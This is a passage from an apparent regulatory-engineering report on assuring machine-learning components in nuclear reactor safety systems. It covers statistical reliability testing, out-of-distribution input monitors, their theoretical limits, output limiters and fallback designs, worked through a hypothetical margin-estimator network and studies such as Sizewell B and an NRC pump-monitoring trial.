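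Operating records cannot show that u is small enough either. If all 94 US reactors had one demand a year for 40 years, and none of those 3,760 demands was unfamiliar, u could still be as high as 0.0008 at 95% confidence. If the component failed on every unfamiliar demand, its probability of failure could then be eight times the target. The licensee must either find another argument that unfamiliar demands are rarer than this or rely on other equipment to detect and handle them.

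### Sizewell B

The best-known nuclear example of statistical testing is Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the English coast. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that its primary protection system would use computers and its secondary system would not. The nuclear inspectorate would not consent to operating the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described plans to test a representative set of the equipment with a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

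Bishop and Povyakalo report that engineers eventually put the final version of the software through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence. The formula requires 4,603 tests for that claim. The engineers could obtain hardware for only one component of the system, and had the same difficulty at Hinkley Point C, where testing was under way in 2020. Bishop and Povyakalo developed a method for working out what tests on separate components show about the whole system, which assumes the worst case for how failures in different components coincide.

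Statistical testing was only part of the independent confidence-building at Sizewell B, which limits what developers of neural networks can learn from that case. Reviewers who have read and analysed conventional code still have some evidence about how it will respond to an accident that the test profile leaves out. A neural network that passed five thousand tests would have the same statistical result, but reviewers would have much less other evidence if the profile was wrong.

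UK licensees still use statistical testing. EDF Energy (2024) lists it as one of two types of black-box testing for building confidence in a system.

### The UK limit on reliability claims

ONR's inspectors use *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which is ONR guidance for conventional software and is due for its next major review in December 2026. Under this guidance, inspectors should limit the claim for a computer-based system to about 3 failures in 10 demands unless the licensee has a robust justification for a lower failure rate. With that justification, the permitted claim depends on the system's safety class, where class 1 is the most important.

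| Safety class | Claim that ONR would initially accept | Best claim if the evidence is strong enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR thinks one failure in 10,000 demands is the lowest failure probability that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, though it accepts that future advances could change this. It wants 95% to 99% confidence in the figure, and says 99% requires about 46,000 tests without a failure. For a plant-wide risk assessment, which normally uses best estimates, 50% confidence may be enough, which requires about 7,000 such tests.

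Specifying the demand profile, building the test equipment and judging the results are harder than running the tests. If each simulated accident takes an hour, 100 computers can finish 46,050 of them in 19 days, so computing time is not the limit. ONR also accepts statistical testing only for systems that respond to demands, which excludes those that work continuously. Statistical testing could therefore be used for the margin estimator's shutdown function, but not for the same network used as a continuous display.

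ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but only to support a case that rests mainly on engineering evidence. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, whose members include ONR and the Canadian regulator, takes the same view in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the latest revision of the Common Position. The task force recommends statistical testing where practicable and calls for "extreme caution" with any claim that the probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000. It also states that the document's positions still apply to machine learning, although it did not update the chapter on reliability in this revision.

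Daniels and Tudor would go further and stop treating software failures as random. They note that software fails in the same way whenever the same circumstances recur, and that aviation's main software standard rejects the failure rates that IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, accepts. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. It could build up 35,040 hours of apparently good evidence over almost four years and then fail the next day. The usual reply is that the arrival of a triggering input is random, which is sound if the engineers know the mix of inputs. In the leap-year example they didn't, because the test period did not include 29 February, which was certain to come.

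### Does an AI component have a measurable failure probability?

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Adelard wrote in 2026 that it is more practical to treat an AI component's failures as random. If the failures are random, it seems engineers should be able to measure how often they occur.

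Adelard takes a narrower position. It accepts that a trained network's failures are systematic in principle, since the same input always produces the same output. But nobody can list the inputs that cause failures, so in practice engineers have to describe the failures statistically. Adelard adds that engineers lack the techniques to model these failures accurately, and doubts that testing alone could give as much confidence in most AI components as in conventional software. The two positions are compatible, because describing failures as random makes it possible to define a probability, but engineers still need the right demand profile to estimate it.

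Taken literally, though, the regulators' statement is too strong. The formula does not depend on how the software came to behave as it does. If the margin estimator's weights are fixed and it passes 2,995 independent tests from a stated profile, the engineers have a valid upper limit on its probability of failure for that profile. In the Common Position, ONR and the Canadian regulator recommend the same kind of evidence for conventional software, while acknowledging that nobody can precisely measure the reliability of any computer-based system. The regulators' statement is easier to defend if it means that no method gives a figure for all the demands a plant might produce, including those that nobody foresaw.

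Researchers are trying to narrow the gap. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented a reliability analysis for control systems that contain machine learning in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*. Their case study used a model that estimates fuel temperature while coolant flow falls in EBR-II, a former US experimental reactor. They describe the work as a demonstration based on limited design and testing information. The NRC has also sponsored research on quantitative models of software failure in digital protection systems.

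### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian methods combine test results with what the assessors believed beforehand, but this does not necessarily reduce the number of tests needed by much. An assessor who initially treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs only one test fewer than the formula requires.

The number falls if the assessors have good reason to expect a reliable system, but they can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian methods need only a more modest statement, such as "we are 90% sure that this system fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands". The calculation assumes the worst distribution that fits the statement, in which the system either only just meets that strict goal or has a failure probability just above the limit that the assessors want to claim.

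Let g be the strict goal, θ the prior belief that the system meets it, and p the claim. After n passes, the assessors can be at least this confident in the claim:

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, a prior belief of 90% requires about 26,600 tests, and one of 50% requires about 51,100. The number of tests therefore depends heavily on the prior. For conventional software, the prior can come from evidence about how carefully the developers wrote and checked the code. Adelard finds that such evidence is weaker for AI, so a regulator should be reluctant to accept 90% merely because a vendor followed a good process. A better prior also does not correct a wrong demand profile.

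### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a limit on a model's error without assuming anything about how the model works. For the margin estimator, the engineers would take 999 simulated accidents that they had not used in training. In each, they would record the largest amount by which the estimate exceeded the simulated margin, then sort these values from smallest to largest. If the 990th value is 2.4 percentage points, the method guarantees with 99% probability that the estimate will not exceed the simulated margin by more than 2.4 points in the next accident.

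If the 999 accidents and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely, then the next accident's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the 990 smallest. The engineers must use one value per accident because successive readings from the same accident are not exchangeable with readings from a new one.

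For a guarantee of 99.99%, the engineers need at least 9,999 accidents and must use the largest error among them as the limit. They need fewer accidents than the 29,956 tests in the table because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of 9,999 accidents that they might have drawn. There is a 37% chance that their set gives a limit that the error will exceed in more than 1 in 10,000 future accidents. To reduce that chance to 5%, they need the full 29,956. The guarantee is also an average over types of accident, so it can hold overall and still fail badly for large pipe breaks.

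Exchangeability fails when the plant meets conditions that the 999 accidents do not represent. Statisticians have developed several variants for shifted data:

- **Weighting.** If pump failures make up 20% of the simulated accidents but 40% of real demands, each simulated pump failure counts double. This works only if the engineers know both percentages, and it cannot give weight to an accident that they never simulated.
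- **Adapting.** The system widens its limit after each error that exceeds it and narrows the limit after the others. It must learn the true answer soon after each prediction. No instrument measures the true margin, and with one demand a year the limit would adapt far too slowly.
- **Allowing for a bounded shift.** If at most 1% of demands come from outside the simulated mix, the engineers add 1 percentage point to the chance of exceeding the limit. A guarantee of 99.99% falls to 98.99%.

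The last variant still faces the problem of unfamiliar demands, because the engineers have to justify the 1%. Conformal prediction may be useful for setting the allowance between the estimate and the shutdown threshold, but it is a poor basis for a claim about accidents that nobody simulated. The Common Position discusses Bayesian testing but does not mention conformal prediction.

### Which numerical claims guidance could accept

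A regulator could accept a claim that applies to one version of the network, one function and one documented demand profile. The applicant would report the number of tests, every failure, the number of earlier versions tested and the confidence level. It would also add an allowance for demands outside the profile, assuming that the network fails on all of them unless other equipment has been shown to handle them.

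The allowance can easily make up most of the result. Suppose the margin estimator passes 29,956 tests, which supports a probability of failure of 0.0001 for demands inside the profile, and the licensee can justify only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands will fall outside it. The claimed probability of failure should then be 0.0011, or about 1 in 900. Another 100,000 passes would reduce it only to about 0.0010.

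Some claims that look similar deserve a refusal:

| Claim | Reason to refuse it |
|---|---|
| The network was right on 99.99% of held-back readings, so it fails on 1 in 10,000 demands | Readings are not demands, and most of them may come from ordinary operation |
| The network has run for ten years without a failure | With one demand a year, ten passes show at 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 26% of demands |
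| The final version passed 2,995 tests, with no record of earlier versions | One of many inadequate versions may have passed by luck |
| The network fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 demands | This would take about 3 million tests, and a tiny error in the demand profile would outweigh them all |

Guidance could also require the licensee to find out how much the network's failure probability affects the plant's risk. The Common Position requires an assessment of how plant risk changes when the reliability target changes, and a research report for ONR recommends using such sensitivity studies to decide how reliable the software needs to be. For the margin estimator, the engineers would recalculate the plant's risk with failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1. If the risk stays acceptable when the network fails on every demand, the regulator has little need for a precise estimate.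 If the risk is acceptable only at 1 in 1,000, the licensee must justify the demand profile as thoroughly as the test results, or change the design so that the plant depends less on the network.

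## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs during operation

Engineers finish their boundary tests and failure statistics before a component enters service. During operation, the plant also needs a way to tell whether each new input resembles the tested ones. An input monitor is a run-time check of whether an input lies inside the input domain.

The margin estimator's monitor receives the same seven measurements as the network, once a second, and may keep a short history of each. It calculates one or more scores from them and compares each with a threshold. If every score is within its threshold, the system uses the network's estimate. Otherwise the monitor rejects the input and the plant relies on something else. The monitor has no access to the true margin, so it may reject an input for which the network's estimate would be accurate, or accept one for which the estimate is wrong.

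### Range, rate and distance checks

The simplest monitor compares each measurement with its limits in the domain document. A rate check divides the change between two readings by the time between them and compares the result with a limit.

Sensor noise can cause false alarms in rate checks. Suppose the noise in a temperature reading has a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The difference between two readings taken one second apart then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71°C. Even when the water temperature is steady, this difference will exceed the limit of 2°C a second about once in 200 readings, or 400 times a day. If the monitor compares readings five seconds apart instead, the noise in the rate falls to 0.14°C a second and false alarms practically disappear, but the monitor takes longer to detect a real change.

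A monitor can also reject a reading that has not changed at all for ten seconds, because a working sensor nearly always shows some noise. This would catch a frozen flow sensor, though not one that drifts.

All these checks treat each measurement separately, so they miss unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the measurements normally move together:

D = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]

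Here x is the list of current readings and m is the list of their averages in the training data. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each reading varies and how closely each pair moves together.

Take just two readings, reactor power and outlet temperature, and standardise them so that +2 means two standard deviations above average. If their values are a and b and their correlation is r, the formula becomes:

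D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

If standardised power and temperature readings have a correlation of 0.95, the pair (+2, +2) gives D² = 0.4 / 0.0975 = 4.1, a Mahalanobis distance of 2.0. The pair (+2, −2) gives D² = 15.6 / 0.0975 = 160, a distance of 12.6. The second distance is much larger because power and temperature normally rise and fall together, so the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of only 0.32. In the second pair they differ by 4, or 12.6 standard deviations. A range check set at three standard deviations for each reading would accept both pairs.

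If the readings follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.7 would reject one ordinary pair in 1,000. The method works best when the training data form a single cluster. If half the training cases have a flow of 100% and the other half 75%, the average is 87.5% and the standard deviation is 12.5 points. A flow of 87.5% then has a distance of zero even though no training case is near it, and every training case has a distance of 1. Engineers can avoid this by calculating a separate distance for each operating mode, or by measuring the distance to the nearest training case.

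*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* describes a test of this method on a network that imitates a slow-running accident simulation. The network predicts 72 hours of an accident in five-minute steps, using its own predictions as inputs for the next step. On average, 3.8% of its predicted accidents were worse than guessing the average value throughout. The researchers measured how far each predicted accident lay from the training data. In about 90% of random pairs of one failed and one successful prediction, the failed one lay farther away.

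With a strict threshold, the screen accepted about 202 of 550 scenarios (36.8%) and sent the rest to the slow simulation. None of the accepted scenarios had failed, but a sample that size shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1.5% of such scenarios would fail. The screen also rejected hundreds of good predictions, which is acceptable in an office, where someone can run the slow simulation instead, but not in a shutdown system. The test covered only one type of accident.

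### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Engineers train it on normal data, so it should rebuild normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the mean squared error over the N readings:

error = (1/N) × Σ (reading − rebuilt reading)²

A simple autoencoder for the two correlated readings could keep only their average and use it for both outputs. It rebuilds (+2, +2) perfectly. For (+2, −2) the average is 0, so the rebuilt pair is (0, 0) and the error is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. It also rebuilds (+20, +20) perfectly, although that pair is far outside the training data.

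| Pair of readings | Range check (−3 to +3) | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+2, +2) | Accepts | 2.0 | 0 |
| (+2, −2) | Accepts | 12.6 | 4 |
| (+20, +20) | Rejects | 20.3 | 0 |

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that linear autoencoders can rebuild inputs arbitrarily far from the training data with no error, and found similar behaviour in more complex autoencoders. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then constructed an image that resembled none of these digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. The problem did not appear in every network they trained, so a developer could easily miss it. Bouman and Heskes advise developers to search for inputs that are far from the data but have a low error. Combining the autoencoder with a range check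 would also help, as the table shows.

Autoencoders have had mixed results on real reactor measurements. At SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, staff measure the neutron flux by inserting copper wires into the core by hand, and a badly inserted wire gives a distorted profile. Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles*, trained one autoencoder for each of four fuel positions, on 51 to 66 normal profiles each. The autoencoders flagged 50% to 73% of the profiles that experts had labelled abnormal, and 67% to 89% of the flagged profiles were abnormal.

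The results were worse at the edge of the core, where the measurements are noisier. At one position there, the average error for abnormal profiles was 0.064, slightly below the threshold of 0.066. Kgolobe and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best scores on the labelled profiles, so the autoencoders might perform worse on new ones.

### Disagreement among models

Engineers can train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their estimates. The networks should agree where there are many training cases and may diverge where there are few. The usual score is the standard deviation of the estimates:

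s = √[Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / (M − 1)]

Here yᵢ is the estimate from one network, ȳ is the average and M is the number of networks. Five estimates of 39, 40, 40, 40 and 41% give a score of 0.7 points. Estimates of 18, 22, 28, 31 and 35% give a score of 6.8 points, and the monitor should reject the input.

Networks can also be wrong in the same way. If the simulator that produced the training data overstates the margin, all five networks will overstate it. They may also have the same S-shaped curves and level off at similar values when pressure falls below the training range.

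*Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) describes a group of neural networks that predicts how quickly the plasma in a fusion reactor becomes unstable. It reports that the most extreme cases tended to have both high disagreement between the networks and a Mahalanobis distance above 4. However, the networks' uncertainty estimates were less accurate in those cases, with a calibration error of 0.089 compared with 0.031 for the most familiar reactor. Before anyone used a warning based on these measures in control, the researchers wanted evidence of how many dangerous cases it would catch for a given share of rejected inputs.

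A single network can also produce its own measure of uncertainty. For a nuclear physics experiment, *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization* (2026) compared a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training data. When a microwave frequency went beyond the training range, the Gaussian process became much less certain, but the neural network's uncertainty did not clearly distinguish frequencies inside that range from those outside it. Adelard warns that such confidence values are approximations at best, and that nobody should treat them as probabilities or use them in reliability calculations.

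### Comparison with a physics model

A monitor can also use physics to predict what a sensor should read and reject the input if the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted readings, is too large. The mock submission that Vilim and colleagues evaluated used this approach to find faults, and Godbole and colleagues describe a similar comparison as the basis of advanced condition monitoring. For the margin estimator, the simplest residual is measured power minus the power calculated from the heat balance.

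The domain document had to allow a mismatch of 30 percentage points because the steady-state formula is wrong for a few seconds after a pump stops. A model that also calculates how quickly the coolant warms up could follow a real pump failure, so the engineers might reduce the limit to 5 points. If the flow reading froze at 100% before the pump stopped, the model would predict a steady outlet temperature while the measured temperature rose by up to 2°C a second. The mismatch would pass 5 points after about one second, plus the sensor delay, instead of five seconds.

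The main advantage of a physics model is that it can remain valid where there are no training data. It still has to be accurate during fast changes, or the engineers will need to loosen the limit again. It also cannot detect a fault that leaves the predicted and measured values in agreement, such as the slipped control rod.

### The NRC's recirculation pump study

NRC researchers tried out an autoencoder in September 2025. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) built two models to monitor the pumps that drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. The report does not set or change NRC guidance. The study deals with equipment faults, but its detector, like an input monitor, has to recognise readings unlike those in its training data.

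All the data came from a simulator for training operators. The researchers ran it at steady full power for about four hours and recorded 46 measurements once a second, for 14,878 time steps. They chose seven of these measurements: reactor power and, for each of two pumps, the flow and the pressures at the upper and lower seals. They then simulated six malfunctions, in each of which one of the pumps ran away, lost its upper seal or lost its lower seal.

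The detector was an autoencoder built from units that retain information from earlier readings. The researchers trained it only on the steady run, divided into overlapping windows, and tried window lengths of 10, 15 and 20 seconds. The final model had 251,783 adjustable parameters. Its average error on the steady run was 0.618, with a standard deviation of 0.061.

The other model, a classifier, named the malfunction. Its data came from 60-second runs in which a malfunction began after five seconds. The researchers simulated each of six malfunctions at 500 severities, from 0.1% to 50%, for a total of 3,000 runs. The report gives the number used for training as 2,400 in one place and 2,700 in another. The classifier was 99.92% accurate. It had no category for normal operation or for an unknown fault, so it would name one of the six malfunctions for any input, and it depended on the detector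 to screen out normal readings.

The researchers tested the two models together on 27 simulated hours. They first set the detector's threshold at the highest error in the steady run, but the detector flagged normal operation. They then doubled the threshold, which put it more than ten standard deviations above the average error. With this threshold, the detector found the malfunction in all 27 runs, and the classifier identified each one correctly.

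| Detection delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 2.1 |
| Average | 7.4 |
| 95th percentile | 42.5 |

Some delays were much longer than the average. Smaller malfunctions also changed the error less, so a higher threshold makes them harder to detect. The researchers calculated each delay as the absolute difference between the time the malfunction started and the time it was detected, so a false alarm three seconds before a malfunction would count as a three-second delay. Villarreal and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the doubled threshold. The detector succeeded in all 27 runs, but even if these were a random sample of real malfunctions, that result would show with 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than 10.5% of them.

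The researchers then added a malfunction they had not planned for, a leaking tube in a heat exchanger. The detector could not distinguish the leak from normal operation. They also trained a new classifier on all seven malfunctions, using the same seven measurements. It performed worse than the original, and adding the leak also affected how it handled the other six. The report gives no figures for these results. The researchers attribute them to the seven measurements not capturing the effects of the leak.

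This failure is more informative than the 27 successes. The researchers trained the detector only on normal operation, so its training data contained no malfunctions. But they selected the seven measurements partly by looking at how the pump malfunctions affected the plant. The tube leak was the only fault that played no part in the design. If the leak barely changed any of the seven readings, the researchers would have needed different measurements, because a more sensitive threshold or a larger network would not have helped much.

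The review *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) describes another reactor monitoring system that could recognise unknown faults and remained accurate when the data were noisy. The two results are compatible because a detector may recognise one unknown fault and miss another. It would therefore be useful for a regulator to know which unknown faults the developers tested.

The pump study's researchers acknowledge other limits. They did not test the detector at reduced power, which it might flag as abnormal even in a healthy plant. The classifier was trained on malfunctions that began suddenly, so it might not recognise gradual ones.

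### Thresholds and false alarms

A monitor that checks one reading a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of them will produce about 86 false alarms a day, or 31,500 a year. If there were only one real disturbance a year, operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If the monitor could shut down the reactor by itself, the false alarms would keep the plant offline almost all the time.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more faults. Suppose a sensor fault shifts a reading by two standard deviations. A threshold that flags 0.1% of normal readings lies 3.1 standard deviations above the average, so it catches only about 14% of the faulty readings. If the monitor averages ten independent readings, the noise in the average is smaller by a factor of √10. At the same false alarm rate, the monitor catches more than 99.9% of faulty averages, but it needs up to ten seconds of faulty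 readings.

Another option is to require several flagged readings in a row. The gain depends heavily on whether the false flags are independent:

| Flags required in a row | False alarms if the flags are independent | False alarms if half of all flags are followed by another | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 a day | 86 a day | None |
| 2 | One every 12 days | 43 a day | 1 second |
| 3 | One every 32 years | 22 a day | 2 seconds |
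| 11 | Practically none | One every 12 days | 10 seconds |

Real plant readings are rarely independent, because a small disturbance in temperature or flow usually lasts more than one second. Overlapping windows make the problem worse because two successive 20-second windows share 19 of their 20 readings. If noise makes the first window look abnormal, the second will probably look abnormal too.

Short records can't show that a threshold is good enough. Suppose a monitor produced no false alarms in the pump study's 14,878 readings. Even if the readings were independent, its true rate could be as high as 17 false alarms a day at 95% confidence. To show that a monitor produces less than one false alarm a year, engineers would need about three years of representative records with no false alarms.

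At the NRC's public meeting in May 2026, a presenter from the diagnostics company Metroscope named alarm noise as one of four main problems in monitoring plant equipment. A presenter from Curtiss-Wright, another vendor, said most of its software's alarms came from bad or unreliable instruments. One suggestion was that the NRC consider two existing standards on alarm management, ISA 18 and IEC 62682. They could help a plant organise its alarms, but an applicant would still have to show that a particular threshold detects faults in time.

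### Unusual conditions that are not dangerous

The French operator EDF has tested detectors on 25 years of data from its Blayais nuclear plant. Leaves and other debris from nearby rivers can clog the plant's cooling water filters and force a reactor to shut down. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) ran 29 detection methods on hourly readings from April 1996 to June 2021. The data included 13 measurements, such as filter pressures, water levels, river flow and wind speed, and covered 20 shutdowns caused by clogging, which fell into six groups.

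Most of the methods found the obvious groups but rarely found the isolated events. Many methods also produced the same false alarms. Two of these, in July 2012 and July 2013, coincided with planned shutdowns of one reactor. Another came in March 2007, when high river flow and a strong spring tide made clogging likely. No reactor shut down then, perhaps because staff had acted in advance.

A detector that learns only what is common can't distinguish harmless unusual events, such as the planned shutdowns, from harmful ones. Engineers could give the monitor a signal that a shutdown is under way, or include planned shutdowns in its training data. Averaging the scores of all 29 methods worked better than most of the methods did individually. EDF had not used any of the methods in operation.

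### Theoretical limits

Even a well-engineered detector can fail. It learns only from familiar inputs but must reject unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can do this in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. The slipped control rod is an example, and more training data would not help.

Detection can be impossible even without an overlap. Suppose the training data contain inlet temperatures of 290°C and 292°C but nothing in between. A reading of 291°C may come from a familiar condition that the data missed or from an unfamiliar one. The engineers cannot tell which from the data, and adding more data will still leave smaller gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that without further assumptions no learning method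 can overcome this, even with no fixed limit on the amount of data.

They also proved that detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A method can then safely accept anything closer than that distance to a training case. If the familiar region also has a limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many training cases are enough. Reactor measurements have a limited range, but accidents often develop continuously from normal operation. Pressure passes through every value between 15.5 and 12.5 MPa, so there may be no gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

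Fang and colleagues found that ordinary fully connected networks can learn to separate non-overlapping inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors meet this condition, but seven sensors with 4,096 possible values each would produce about 2 × 10²⁵ combinations, far too many to include in training.

These theorems concern methods that have to work for every pattern of data in a broad class. A method can still do well at a particular plant, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties. An applicant would therefore have to show which properties its data have. The theorems also do not rule out checks against written limits. If the domain document sets a lower limit of 12.5 MPa, ordinary code can enforce it perfectly, but the engineers still have to show that 12.5 MPa is the right limit.

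### Does the monitor have to meet safety standards?

If the plant relies on the monitor to stop a wrong estimate from delaying a shutdown, the monitor is part of the safety function and should meet the same standards as the rest of it. Otherwise a licensee could respond to doubts about one network by adding another that nobody has examined properly.

Conventional range, rate and physics checks can meet existing software standards. A Mahalanobis check is a borderline case because its parameters are estimated from data. For seven measurements, however, it has only seven averages and 28 distinct covariances, and a reviewer can work out exactly which inputs it accepts. An autoencoder with 251,783 parameters is much harder to assess than the margin estimator itself, which has 145.

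Adelard observes that a monitor driven by training data has many of the same assurance problems as the AI it monitors. Both can also be affected by the same error in the data. For example, if a sensor froze unnoticed while the plant was collecting training data, both models may treat its false reading as normal. Adelard concludes that designers should not rely heavily on monitors to catch out-of-distribution errors, and should make the AI component more robust and analyse what would happen if detection failed.

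Regulators could reasonably allow a learned monitor as an extra. The licensee could meet the safety requirement with conventional checks and add an autoencoder that can only reject more inputs. The licensee would claim no benefit from the autoencoder in the safety case, so it would not have to prove how many faults the autoencoder finds. It would still have to show that the extra rejections are safe, particularly during an accident, when a false alarm could take the network out of use when it is needed.

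Images are harder to monitor because simple limits rarely describe them. Adelard gives the example of a system designed for certain lighting conditions. Checking the light in each image may be beyond current technology, so Adelard suggests the plant could control the surroundings instead, such as by installing lights and measuring their brightness. For the weld inspection system, the equivalent would be to check the X-ray machine's settings before each exposure.

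### Evidence that guidance could ask for

Guidance could require an applicant to report missed detections for each kind and severity of fault. It could also call for the number of false alarms per year in every permitted operating mode, including start-up and planned power changes. Both sets of results should come from the same threshold, because a vendor could otherwise report the detection rate at a low threshold and the false alarm rate at a high one.

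The limit on detection delay should come from the accident analysis. For example, if the margin in one accident falls from 40% to 10% in 12 seconds, and the control rods need three seconds to enter the core, that leaves nine seconds for the monitor and the shutdown logic combined. A detector with a 95th percentile delay of 42.5 seconds will sometimes be far too late, even if its average delay is 7.4 seconds.

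The most valuable evidence would come from testing on faults that the developers kept entirely out of the design. Fault-diagnosis researchers already use a version of this test. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) describes a task in which a model trains on normal operation and some known faults, then has to name the known faults and reject the others as unknown. In *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), the known faults are damage to the inner or the outer ring of a bearing, and the unknown fault combines the two. The model treats a case as unknown if it lies more than three standard deviations from the nearest known type, or if the nearest type is not clearly closer than the next.

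A test for nuclear use should be more demanding than that. A combination of two known faults may resemble both, and a seal failure on one pump is a weak test if the developers have already studied the same failure on the other. An independent team could choose the faults, as with the secret tests of the network. The faults should have different physical causes from the known ones, and the developers should choose their measurements before learning what the faults are. For example, the team could test a pump monitor with a tube leak. If the monitor misses the fault, the developers may need to add a sensor.

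Even good results would support only a limited claim. In the earlier example, 1% of demands fell outside the tested profile and the network failed on half of them, which added 0.005 to its probability of failure. If a monitor caught 90% of those failures, 0.0005 would remain, which is five times the target of 1 in 10,000. The monitor would have to catch 98% of them just to bring this contribution down to the target. An applicant could support that figure at 95% confidence with 149 successful tests, but only if the test faults were a fair sample of the unfamiliar events the plant will meet, and nobody can guarantee that they are.

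## Limiting outputs and falling back to a safe state

An input monitor will miss some unfamiliar inputs, and the network will sometimes be wrong on familiar ones, so the rest of the plant has to tolerate bad estimates. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggested using conventional systems to limit the AI component's inputs and outputs, so that engineers might trust the wider architecture instead of the component.

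An output limiter is conventional software or hardware that keeps the AI component's output within set limits. A fallback is the conventional function, operator action or safe plant state that takes over when the system flags the component as unreliable.

### Following one bad estimate through the plant

Suppose the plant has a conventional rule that shuts the reactor down whenever a coolant pump slows at high power. In most core conditions the shutdown is needless, because the reactor could lose one pump and still keep a margin of 20% or more. The owner hopes the margin estimator will prevent these needless shutdowns.

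The flow sensor freezes at 100%. Later, a pump stops while the heat is unusually concentrated in one part of the core. The true margin starts to fall by 2.5 percentage points a second, but the network's estimate falls much more slowly because it still receives a flow reading of 100%.

If the network only advises operators, the pump rule still shuts the reactor down within about a second. But the bad estimate could mislead operators about what happened, so the display should go blank when the monitor rejects an input. Some software holds the last accepted value instead, which would leave a reassuring number on the screen.

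Suppose the owner has now connected the network to the shutdown system, with the pump rule as a fallback that acts only when the monitor has rejected the network's inputs. The shutdown threshold is still 17%, and the control rods, which take three seconds to enter the core, must still be in before the true margin reaches 10%.

| Seconds after the pump stops | True margin | What happens |
|---|---|---|
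| 0 | 40% | The flow reading stays at 100% |
| 6 | 25% | The network estimates 36%, the limiter passes it, and the heat-balance check rejects the input |
| 7 | 22.5% | After a second rejection, the decision logic switches to the pump rule, which demands a shutdown |
| 9 | 17.5% | Last moment at which the rods could have started to move |
| 10 | 15% | The rods are fully in |

The fallback works, with two seconds to spare, because it measures pump speed. A rule that compared power with flow would not have triggered, because it would have used the same frozen sensor and both values would have been 100%.

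### What an output limiter can catch

Adelard describes three ways to limit an output. The component's design may allow only certain values, conventional software may cap the value, or a physical stop may prevent a valve from opening too far. If the plant is safe for every value still possible, safety does not depend on whether the component chose the right one.

Limiting the output works for some control tasks. A network could adjust a valve between 40% and 45% open to save energy if the engineers have shown that every position in that range is safe. If it adjusts several valves, they must show that every combination of positions is safe. They should also check how fast the output may move, because Adelard warns that small changes in the input can make an AI component's output oscillate.

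A margin estimate is different, because no value is safe in itself. A limiter that allows estimates from 0% to 50% will stop an estimate of 900%, but it will pass the 36% in the pump accident and the steady 28% that the network outputs when pressure falls far below its training range.

A limit in the wrong direction can cause an accident. Engineers might smooth the estimate by letting it fall by no more than one percentage point a second. If the true margin then fell from 40% at 2.5 points a second, it would reach zero after 16 seconds, but even a perfect network's estimate would take 23 seconds to fall to the shutdown threshold of 17%. A lower limit of 20% on the estimate would prevent the network from ever triggering a shutdown. For this function, the limiter should restrict how high the estimate can go and how fast it can rise, but let it fall freely.

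### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance, also called the simplex architecture, is a general pattern for using a component that engineers cannot fully verify. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple, verified controller is the backup, and a decision module switches from the first to the second. The module must switch while the simple controller can still recover the system, but it does not need to check whether the complex controller is right.

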